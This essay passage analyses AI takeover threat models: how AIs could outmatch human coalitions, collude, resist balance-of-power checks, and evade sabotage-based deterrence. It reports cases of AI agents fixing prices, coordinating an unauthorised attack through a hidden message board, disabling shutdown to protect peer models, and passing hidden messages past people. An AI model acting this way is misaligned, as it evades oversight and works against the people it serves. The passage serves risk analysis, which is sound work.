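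The argument holds even if AI has no goals of its own, as long as it obeys the wrong person and can replace enough people in the right jobs. A president with excellent strategic advice still depends on the soldiers outside the palace until machines can do their work, and people have to build, install and guard those machines. Until then, these soldiers and workers have the same power as Myerson's captains. But they have to notice what is happening and act together before they lose that power, and the ruler may need only a few of them.

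A leader who replaces his human helpers with AI systems comes to depend on those systems instead. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power through AI systems has to trust them, and can no longer easily use people to control them. If the systems have goals of their own, the leader is relying on them with no other helpers to hold them in check.

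*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this kind of influence without anyone deliberately seizing power. Economies serve human wants partly because firms need workers and customers. States respond to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and cooperation, and a culture has to appeal to the people who pass it on. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Each step can look sensible, because a firm that keeps its human staff loses business to competitors that replace theirs with AI.

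The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that make money without workers can lobby for laws that favour AI, and a state funded by taxes on those companies has less to fear from a strike. Some political scientists see a similar pattern in oil states, whose governments can pay for an army without taxing their people much.

People could resist the tendency that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Citizens can still vote after they stop earning wages, and pensioners do well in many democracies although few of them work. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old and who would object if a government stopped counting votes. The tendency would be harder to resist if nobody the state depended on had a reason to object.

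### Contract and property rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose using law to give AI systems a reason to keep people around. They consider roughly human-level systems, as Goldstein does in his argument about war. Today such a system would be its developer's property. The company could switch it off or retrain it if its goals proved inconvenient, so the system would have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to strike first.

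They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A treaty against attacking would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off would not help on its own either, since AI systems would expect people to withdraw it when it became burdensome.

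Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, a bargain small enough for a court to enforce. If an attack would bring either side 5,000 and each trade brings both sides 3, then after 1,667 trades both have gained more than they would have by attacking. Rights would also give AI systems something to lose, which matters because a fine cannot deter an agent that owns nothing and already expects its owner to delete it.

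The arithmetic leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. If each side values the next trade at 99.9 per cent of the present one, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. Trade must be worth more to each side, after discounting, than everything it could seize, which here requires a discount factor above 0.9994 per trade. With billions of trades a year the factor might easily be that high, so discounting does not refute the proposal.

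Trade does not remove the danger of a first strike either. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game with trade is a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will not attack. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. They suggest granting AI systems rights early, while people could still exploit the systems for profit, because giving up that profit would be a costly and therefore believable sign of peaceful intentions.

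The gains from trade may also end. Salib and Goldstein's peaceful equilibrium requires an indefinite series of trades. If both sides can foresee when AI systems will no longer need people, the reasoning about a known last round applies, and people might prefer to fight while they still can. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could win with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They expect such an AI to be far off. But AI systems could stop gaining from trade before then if energy becomes the scarce resource, and one might then attack even at some risk to itself.

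Rights might also hasten that point by letting AI systems grow rich and buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny them rights to copy themselves freely, to improve themselves or to keep their activities private, and would impose heavy penalties for building up power. They argue that rights cannot make conflict more likely, because without rights it is practically certain. That argument depends on the game they start from. If people could control such systems by other means, or decline to build them, granting rights might create a new danger. The AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) also covers whether companies could profit from building AI systems that have rights. If the systems kept most of their earnings, companies would lobby hard against the law.

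Salib and Goldstein argue that trade prevents violence. They cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded and now fight less, and an experiment in which Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of states also find that trade is associated with peace. In all these cases, however, neither side could easily replace the other. Saumitra Jha, who studied the Indian cities, attributes their tolerance to Muslim traders' overseas networks, which Hindus could neither seize nor easily copy. His explanation supports the proposal only while people can offer AI systems something equally hard to take or imitate.

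In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that this depends on whether people keep an advantage at producing something. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi defends AI property rights without relying on such an advantage. He says people could live on income from shares, land and bonds even if AI systems did not want to hire them. He argues that AI systems that hold property under the same laws as people would hesitate to rob them, for fear of undermining a system that the AI systems also rely on.

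This replaces dependence on human labour with dependence on a shared rule, which could last after human labour loses its value. But AI systems would need the rule only in their dealings with one another. If they could all recognise a line between their own property and people's, they could abolish people's property rights and keep their own. The slave-owners in Hart's example did much the same when they respected one another's property and counted other people as part of it.

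## How an AI could come to outmatch the human group

An AI could reason better than any person and still be much weaker than the eight billion people who control the power stations, factories and armies. To escape the checks described so far, it would have to outmatch the largest coalition that people could form and hold together. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, in which an actor's lead in technology or anything else is large enough for it to take over the world.

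### Where an advantage could come from

Superior reasoning mostly weakens the checks that depend on information, since an AI that reasons better than its opponents can hide its wrongdoing, bluff about its strength and forge messages between them. Bostrom also imagined a system that could break into computers everywhere, get rich quickly, design cheap and decisive weapons and build better versions of itself. But reasoning alone does not protect an AI's hardware, and in Hobbes's terms, people remain its equals as long as any of them can reach and destroy it.

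An AI's speed weakens the checks that take time, above all forming a coalition. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, agents are typically several times faster than people at the software tasks they complete. Customers can already pay twice the price for a mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If governments need 30 days to agree on a response, an AI that works ten times as fast has the equivalent of 300 days to prepare for it.

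The threat of retaliation may also deter a faster agent less. If an agent discounts the future by 1 per cent for each day of its own work, then at human speed it gives a punishment 30 days away 74 per cent of its full weight. At ten times that speed, it does 300 days of work in those 30 days, so the weight falls to 5 per cent. Nobody knows whether an AI would discount in this way.

Unlike a person, who has only one body, an AI can run as many copies in different places, so the loss of one may matter little to the rest unless they all run in a few data centres. Having many copies also weakens any check that relies on people outnumbering their opponent, such as a crowd surrounding a strong man. The copies could also replace the human helpers on whom rulers have always depended.

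A larger group gains little from its numbers if its members quarrel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that computers can exchange trillions of learned parameters, while people exchange a few bits a second through language. If copies of an AI shared the same aims, none would free-ride or take an opponent's bribe, so people could not divide them as Qin divided its rivals.

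But copies of one model do not automatically share aims. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents worked together efficiently when they used one another as tools, but had trouble working as peers with their own goals. In one experiment, three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing at first that the others existed. In such conflicts, more capable agents sometimes locked accounts and shut down processes before working out the cause of the problem. This weakness may be temporary. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would soon train agents to cooperate instead of merely instructing them to.

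When an AI controls physical resources, people have less power to check it by leaving or refusing to work. Such control also matters a great deal in war. But an AI without its own chips, electricity and robots depends on whoever provides them, however clever, fast or numerous it is.

### Winning by numbers

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI of human-level ability could be enough for a takeover. Many early arguments had imagined a system far more intelligent than people. The essay's figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need.

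Karnofsky supposed that the first such system would appear around 2036 and could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. By Cotra's estimates, the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the American armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each, so Karnofsky thought there might soon be billions.

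Because five to ten per cent is a minority, Karnofsky's conclusion depends on the growth that follows, or on most people staying out of the fight. It also depends on the copies acting together against humanity, which he assumed for the sake of argument. He accepted that people could switch off the servers, but expected that so many skilled agents would find human allies and places where nobody could reach them.

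### When one system jumps ahead

Many companies and governments will have AI, and each might use its own AIs to stop the others' AIs from taking over. Karnofsky argued that this balance would not help if the AIs preferred one another to people, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of people.

Bengio is more hopeful about the defenders and agrees that a large and varied set of safe AIs should help people counter a rogue AI of comparable intelligence. He worries most that someone might discover a better algorithm, apply it with the data and computing power that companies already use, and end up with a system far more intelligent than any other.

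The size of the jump matters because the defenders' strengths add up. If one of ten equally strong systems turned on the rest, it would have to become more than nine times as strong as each of the others to beat them all. If every system's strength doubled every four months, a rogue further along the same path would need a lead of almost 13 months. A discovery that multiplied its strength by ten would immediately put it ahead of the other nine combined. They might reproduce the discovery a month later, but that may be too late. Bengio would therefore restrict access to superhuman systems until someone has shown them to be safe.

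### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A strong agent might also pull ahead without attacking anyone. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, is about whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly everything.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all human work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would itself speed up. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much. His simplest model has no trade and no copying of technology, and a country's output after *t* years is

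*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. In the example below, one economy starts at 60 and grows by 5 per cent a year at first, while the other starts at 40 and grows by 3.3 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
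|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

By the formula, the larger economy becomes infinite in year 20, so the model can hold only until growth meets some physical limit.

Countries that trade freely grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a bloc of all the other countries would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. No country can make everything it needs, especially advanced chips, so a break in trade would hurt the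 leader too. But if it cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share and could recover within a few years or even weeks.

Davidson considers copying a more serious obstacle. Followers can buy the leader's robots and take them apart instead of inventing their own. An AI that can do brilliant engineering is also most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Competing American firms would sell their AI's help to, say, German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay replied that secrets would leak far less once AIs had replaced the staff who know them.

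Davidson also considers whether the members of a winning bloc could trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. Under the rule for self-enforcing coalitions that Acemoglu and colleagues proved for nearly equal agents, a bloc of 51 would break up, but one of 63 would hold. Davidson thinks a common ideology might unite a bloc, and that a single country's government could stop its own economy from splitting.

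He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a determined effort to stop them from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that tightens its controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. The leader might then make its position permanent by claiming the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth. This argument leaves out military force, and countries that expected to fall behind permanently would have the usual motive for a preventive attack.

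### People, experiments and factories

Any large state can already plan, spy and fight better than any of its citizens, and a big company knows more than any of its customers. Both still depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. So does the country that outgrows the world in Davidson's model, unless machines have taken over enough of its jobs. An AI made up of many copies escapes this check only if the copies obey or all want the same thing. Anthropic's agents fought over which programming language to use, which is some evidence that copies can get in one another's way, but little evidence that any of them would refuse an order to harm people.

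Intelligence also brings smaller gains where progress has to wait for experiments. If a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for results, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish it in just over four years, and thinking even faster could not bring the total below four. Better reasoning can shorten the waiting by choosing more useful experiments or running more of them at once, but a study of aging in mice still has to wait for the mice to age.

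The evidence so far fits this objection. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly. But an agent that wants power may not need slow experiments. Breaking into a network and persuading an official both give quick results, so the slowness of experiments protects people much better against new weapons than against theft or deception.

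Factories take time to build, too. Davidson asks whether a single company with a monopoly on the best AI could outgrow the world. It would need more machines and buildings than everyone else, who own about $400 trillion worth. If it started with $1 trillion worth and doubled its stock every month, it would pass them in nine months. Davidson first estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after human-level AI arrived. At that pace the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world built nothing. He now considers faster doubling more plausible, because AI that had improved its own software might by then be well beyond human level.

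### Conquerors with small armies

An agent may be able to take over the world without holding half its resources. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticises the simple view that a would-be ruler must first become stronger than everyone else combined, citing three European commanders of the early sixteenth century as counterexamples.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque to cunning and modest advantages in technology, and thinks AI could succeed in the same way. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Europeans with him, seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal, which gave it a hold on the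 trade of the Indian Ocean.

Local allies contributed much to these conquests. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés at first and then joined him. They took in what was left of his army after the Aztecs drove it from the capital in 1520, and tens of thousands of local warriors took part in the final siege. Pizarro arrived just after Atahualpa won a civil war against his half-brother, and found many peoples ready to turn on the Incas. In Goa, a local privateer named Timoji encouraged Afonso to attack and helped him.

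Disease helped the Spanish in the Americas. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook chapter, credits it as much as Spanish arms and strategy for the victory. Kokotajlo correctly answers that disease did nothing for Afonso, but Afonso took ports, which is much less than conquering an empire.

Kokotajlo's three cases are also all successes, so they show that a small force can win, but not how often one does. Another small force failed after Pánfilo de Narváez marched it into Florida in 1528. Of its some 300 men, four are known to have survived.

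Numerical comparisons of strength are most useful for understanding coalitions. If the Aztecs have a strength of 10, their local enemies 9 and the Spaniards 2, the Spaniards have less than a tenth of the total, but the side they join wins. Their allies might then have removed them, and by the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues, those allies should have asked beforehand whether they themselves would be safe after the victory. But the Tlaxcalans, who joined the Spaniards, could hardly have known that ships would keep bringing more Spaniards while epidemics kept killing their own people. A coalition of everyone in Mexico would have crushed Cortés in 1519, but he was close to preponderant because the Mexicans could not form one.

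An AI could likewise win with far less than half the world's strength if people feared their human rivals more than they feared it. It could offer help to several rivals at once. But people today have an advantage over the Tlaxcalans, since they can share information across continents and have had years of warning about what such an ally might become.

### AI in late 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness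 check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, while errors in the human completion times could more than double or halve the horizons.

These are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Agents do worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. However, they rated the newest models borderline acceptable, up from clearly inadequate a year before.

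Everyday work inside AI companies is harder still for agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

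Even so, AI is already speeding up the research that produces it, and this could lead to the sudden jump Bengio describes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

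The most striking result on numbers and coordination comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, the company published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which one researcher and dozens of agents had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. The agents received 60 statements to prove, one sentence on the overall route, 47 smaller results from the earlier proof and a shared database. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They used a third as much text as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

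Coordination also mattered in a less orderly task. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and they found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The agents with the forum also produced about four times as much text and searched more widely. On the same code, both groups produced about the same amount of text per flaw found.

The Fermat experiment allows a rough check on Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies. The team produced about 2 billion tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. At Fable 5.2's listed price of $40 per million, those tokens cost $80,000, or about $2.80 per agent per hour. At that rate, a company could keep some 400,000 such agents working day and night for a year for $10 billion. That is more agents than Google has employees, but roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure,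 which he based on the computing power he expected around 2036. The number of agents would be lower if the estimate included the cost of what they read, and higher if Anthropic's own costs are well below its prices.

None of these numbers measures power. Anthropic's agents worked on machines that people supplied, towards a goal that people chose, and nobody was trying to stop them from proving the theorem. Their environments were sealed and had no internet access, and another program checked every command before it ran. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that people there still set the research priorities, judged the results and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

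Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. An agent with a 27-hour horizon is therefore not 27 times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, and nobody can put either figure into a contest success function to calculate that agent's chance of beating a human coalition. More informative measurements would include how many people would act on an AI's requests against their employer's wishes, how much hardware it could keep running after its owner tried to shut it down, and how long governments would need to agree on a response.

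## Whether rival AIs or limits on leaders could keep a balance

If nobody can measure how close an AI is to outmatching people, one precaution is to keep any single AI from outmatching the rest. Several AIs of similar ability might check one another as people do, or governments might stop any company or country from getting far ahead. Both approaches require someone to notice an attempt to dominate and be able to punish it.

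### The case for many AIs

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the online book *Gaming the Future*, argues that people already live with large institutions that are far more capable than any individual. The framers of the US Constitution kept such institutions in check by limiting their powers and setting them against one another, and accepted that this would make government slower. AIs with different goals could join a similar system and trade with people and with each other. An AI that is small compared with the whole system has a stake in the rules, because they let it draw on everyone else's work.

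The Foresight Institute concedes that a balance between rivals can break down once one entity grows almost as large as the rest of the world combined. But a group of AIs acting together could reach that size even if each one were small. The Constitution works partly because politicians find it hard to collude, and AIs may find it easier.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care less about what AIs want than about whether AIs obey a law they share with people. He compares living among vastly more capable AIs to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mostly want neighbours who will respect their property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that modest savings could keep many of a person's descendants alive if property rights stay secure.

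Hanson's hope and the proposals for AI property rights share a weak point, because both depend on AIs applying the same law to people as to one another. States have sometimes kept the peace among themselves by sacrificing a weaker country. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria, each afraid of the others' growth, preserved a rough balance by dividing all of Poland among themselves. AIs might likewise restrain one another without protecting anyone weaker.

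### A balance that leaves people out

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, considers a world with 20 superintelligences that all have different goals. He thinks the obvious equilibrium is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

His reason is that superintelligences could examine one another's code to check whether a promise was genuine, which people could not do. Suppose people ask an AI that wants paperclips to check the designs of an AI that wants staples. The staples AI could commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the paperclip AI can verify that commitment, it gains more by staying quiet than by warning people.

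The ruling-coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues gives a similar result even if nobody can verify promises. Suppose three AIs have powers of 8, 10 and 13, and humanity acts as one side with a power of 1. The total is 32, so a coalition needs more than 16 to remove everyone else.

| Coalition | Power | Would it hold together? |
|---|---|---|
| Any two AIs | 18 to 23 | No, the stronger would remove the weaker |
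| The 8, the 10 and people | 19 | No, the 10 has more than half |
| The 8, the 13 and people | 22 | No, the 13 has more than half |
| The 10, the 13 and people | 24 | No, the 13 has more than half |
| All three AIs | 31 | Yes, none outweighs the other two |

The three AIs therefore remove people and then live in peace. Each is safe from the others, but this does not protect people.

The AIs gain very little by removing people. The share of the AI with a power of 8, for example, rises from 25 to 25.8 per cent. In the model, removing people destroys none of the prize, and people add nothing to it. All three AIs would do better to leave people alone if removing them destroyed more than 1/32 of the prize (about 3 per cent), or if people's work added more than 1/32 to it. However, AIs that can bargain can instead let people keep only part of their share. If removal would destroy 1 per cent of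 the prize, they can insist that people keep no more than 1 per cent.

People do much better when some of the AIs need them as a counterweight. If people's power is 3 instead of 1, they can join the 8 and the 10 in a coalition of 21 that removes the strongest AI. No member is stronger than the other two combined, so the coalition holds, and people get 14 per cent of the prize. But if all the AIs then triple in power while people stay at 3, the proportions are the same as in the first example, and the AIs remove people. Playing AIs off against one another may therefore work for a while and then stop working, even if the balance among the AIs does not change.

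An AI that cared about people might help, but in this example it could not outvote the other two, because any two of the AIs have more than half of the power. It could protect people only if the other two had to destroy it first. Destroying it would leave two unequal AIs, so the weaker one would refuse to attack because it would expect the stronger one to remove it next.

The LessWrong essay *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* gives a simpler reason to expect the strong to combine. The strong can talk to one another faster and more often than to the weak, so their deals tend to serve themselves, even if they hate each other. The essay compares people to a tribe that tries to play two industrial nations against each other without understanding the nations' history. A commenter objected that colonial powers fought each other constantly and that some peoples, such as the Cherokee,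 fared better than others, partly because of which side they chose. The objection is fair, but it mostly shows that the strong may fail to cooperate, and the Cherokee still lost most of their land.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for AIs like today's. Checking a promise in a short program is much easier than finding one among the billions of learned numbers that make up a modern AI model, and an AI could also show its partner one model and run another. So AIs might face the same commitment problems as people for some time. But if removing people were quick and profitable, AIs would not need to trust one another for long.

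### Making collusion difficult

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent AIs from colluding, or secretly cooperating against the people they work for. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed dividing large tasks among many specialised systems instead of handing them to one powerful agent. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Some AIs would compete to propose plans and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, and further AIs would carry it out in small steps and monitor the results.

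Drexler lists conditions that make it harder for AIs to collude. There should be many AIs with different histories and opposed objectives, and a single defector should be enough to expose a plot. The AIs should communicate only through limited channels, know little about the wider situation, and treat each problem as a one-off, so that none can reward or punish another later. The last condition deliberately removes the repeated dealings that let people cooperate.

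Diversity matters because it makes the critics' decisions independent. Suppose ten AIs review a plan with a hidden danger, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 11 per cent. If they are copies that always decide alike, it is 80 per cent.

Limits on an AI's communication are harder to enforce than they sound. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but it could discuss the weather. When someone asked about Microsoft shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. People couldn't interpret the remark, but another AI worked out what it meant.

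Drexler expects developers to want most of these restrictions anyway, because independent critics improve reliability. But connected agents can be far more productive, as Anthropic's were when they used a shared forum to search for security flaws. A company that keeps its agents apart may lose such gains, so competition will push against Drexler's design unless customers or regulators insist on it. His argument is also about systems that answer questions while people control what they know, so it is less reassuring about agents that act in the world for weeks and can find one another.

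### What AI agents do together

Economists have tested some of these conditions by letting AI agents set prices. Sellers collude when they keep prices high for fear of starting a price war, even if they never discuss it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the model DeepSeek-R1 run competing firms over many periods. They instructed "patient" sellers to maximise long-run profit. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level, which is the equilibrium price if the firms competed only once.

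| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

These results mostly support Drexler. Collusion weakened when there were more agents, when their objectives differed and when they had unequal information, but not when they differed in ability. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, set the high price, and the smaller one, with 14 billion, followed.

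Having more agents does not always keep them in check. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level. Four of the firms held 95 per cent of the market, so it was closer to a market of four. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found, using GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that communication makes collusion easier. Oversight reduced collusion, but sellers under pressure to act urgently could still keep prices up. Colluding sellers often earned less overall, but that may change as developers tune agents for profit. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with optimised instructions colluded more steadily.

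A price cartel is a small example of a balance that doesn't protect those outside it. The sellers hold one another in check through the threat of retaliation, and buyers pay higher prices as a result.

Agents can also cooperate without being given a shared profit to protect. As recently as January 2026, *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. But that summer, OpenAI agents in a security test set up an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated at OpenAI's offices. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on the board, and that some risked their own chances in the test to help the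 group. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process.

Whether Drexler's remedies would stop such behaviour depends on why it happens. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put three models in a simulated economy where each had to pay 10 credits a round to keep running. The models chose how to divide credits and tasks between themselves and another AI, and the prompt's description of that AI varied.

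Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other AI's credits as highly as its own and would accept being shut down to keep the other AI running. The main exception was an AI that spent its spare credits on video games. Telling Fable that its choices would be public made little difference, so it was probably not seeking a reputation. GPT Sol 5.6 valued another AI's credits as highly as its own only if the prompt described that AI as its "continuation", its "fork" or having similar goals, and it was more generous when its choices were public. This suggests that making AIs different from one another and hiding their past choices might discourage Sol from colluding but would do little to discourage Fable.

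These results are weak grounds for predicting what either model would do elsewhere. Sol often accepted shutdown to give its "continuation" 10,000 credits but almost never did so for a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour in such settings changes easily with the framing. Their experiments also included no human recipients, so they do not show whether Fable would be as generous to a person.

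People may cooperate with AIs more readily than they should. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to their partner every round. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit for tat, which answers each defection with another, and 40 per cent used it. Nobody used it with an AI partner. Instead, the most common strategy, also used by 40 per cent, was to cooperate whatever the AI did. The AIs rarely gave people cause to retaliate, since almost every breakdown began with a human defection. But unconditional cooperation offers no protection against an AI that later starts to cheat.

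People can still bargain hard when they expect a contest. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a game of conquest and negotiation, they won 41.5 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the standard AI players and about as often as the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were tougher negotiators and promised their opponents less.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could try to stop any rival from getting far ahead, rather than rely on AIs to check one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers can already do this. A state that raced towards superintelligence would threaten the others whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no state would race. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction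 of the Cold War.

Rival states would do both the detecting and the punishing. Their spies would find out what a project was doing. Their governments could then covertly interfere with the system's training, launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities. Burying a data centre for protection would make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

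Successful sabotage denies a state the prize and also imposes a loss. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and would lose 20 if rivals wrecked its project. It will hold back only if it thinks they have more than an 83 per cent chance of stopping it in time. If it values dominance at 1,000, that threshold rises to 98 per cent. If rivals also threaten its other assets, so that it would lose 100 instead of 20, the thresholds fall to 50 and 91 per cent. Deterring a state from pursuing a prize as large as permanent dominance therefore requires almost certain detection.

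Such certainty is hard to get because satellites can detect a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AIs that examine the code on site and report only whether the project keeps to its limits. That would protect commercial secrets, but it would make the states' security depend on one AI reporting honestly on another.

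Rivals may also have little time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that AIs doing AI research could fit ten years of progress into one. If rivals need two months to confirm a breach and agree on a response, a project at that speed will have made 20 months of progress. Sabotage that comes too late may face an opponent able to defeat it, whereas a missile launch could still provoke retaliation even late in the Cold War.

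States must also be willing to carry out the threat, but each would prefer that another rival take the risk of attacking a nuclear power. If they are all eager to strike, a false rumour could start a war. The Foresight Institute sees the same incentives as Hendrycks and colleagues but draws the opposite conclusion. It warns that the belief that someone will soon be able to take over the world gives others a reason to destroy them first, even if the belief is wrong. Whether fear of sabotage leads to restraint or to an early attack depends on how well inspections can show that a state is not racing.

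Even a stable standoff would protect only some of those at risk. It gives influence to states that can carry out sabotage, while everyone else depends on those states sharing their interests. It also relies on governments fearing the loss of a project, and an AI that had already copied itself onto computers in many countries would have no single project for sabotage to target.

### Pacing development

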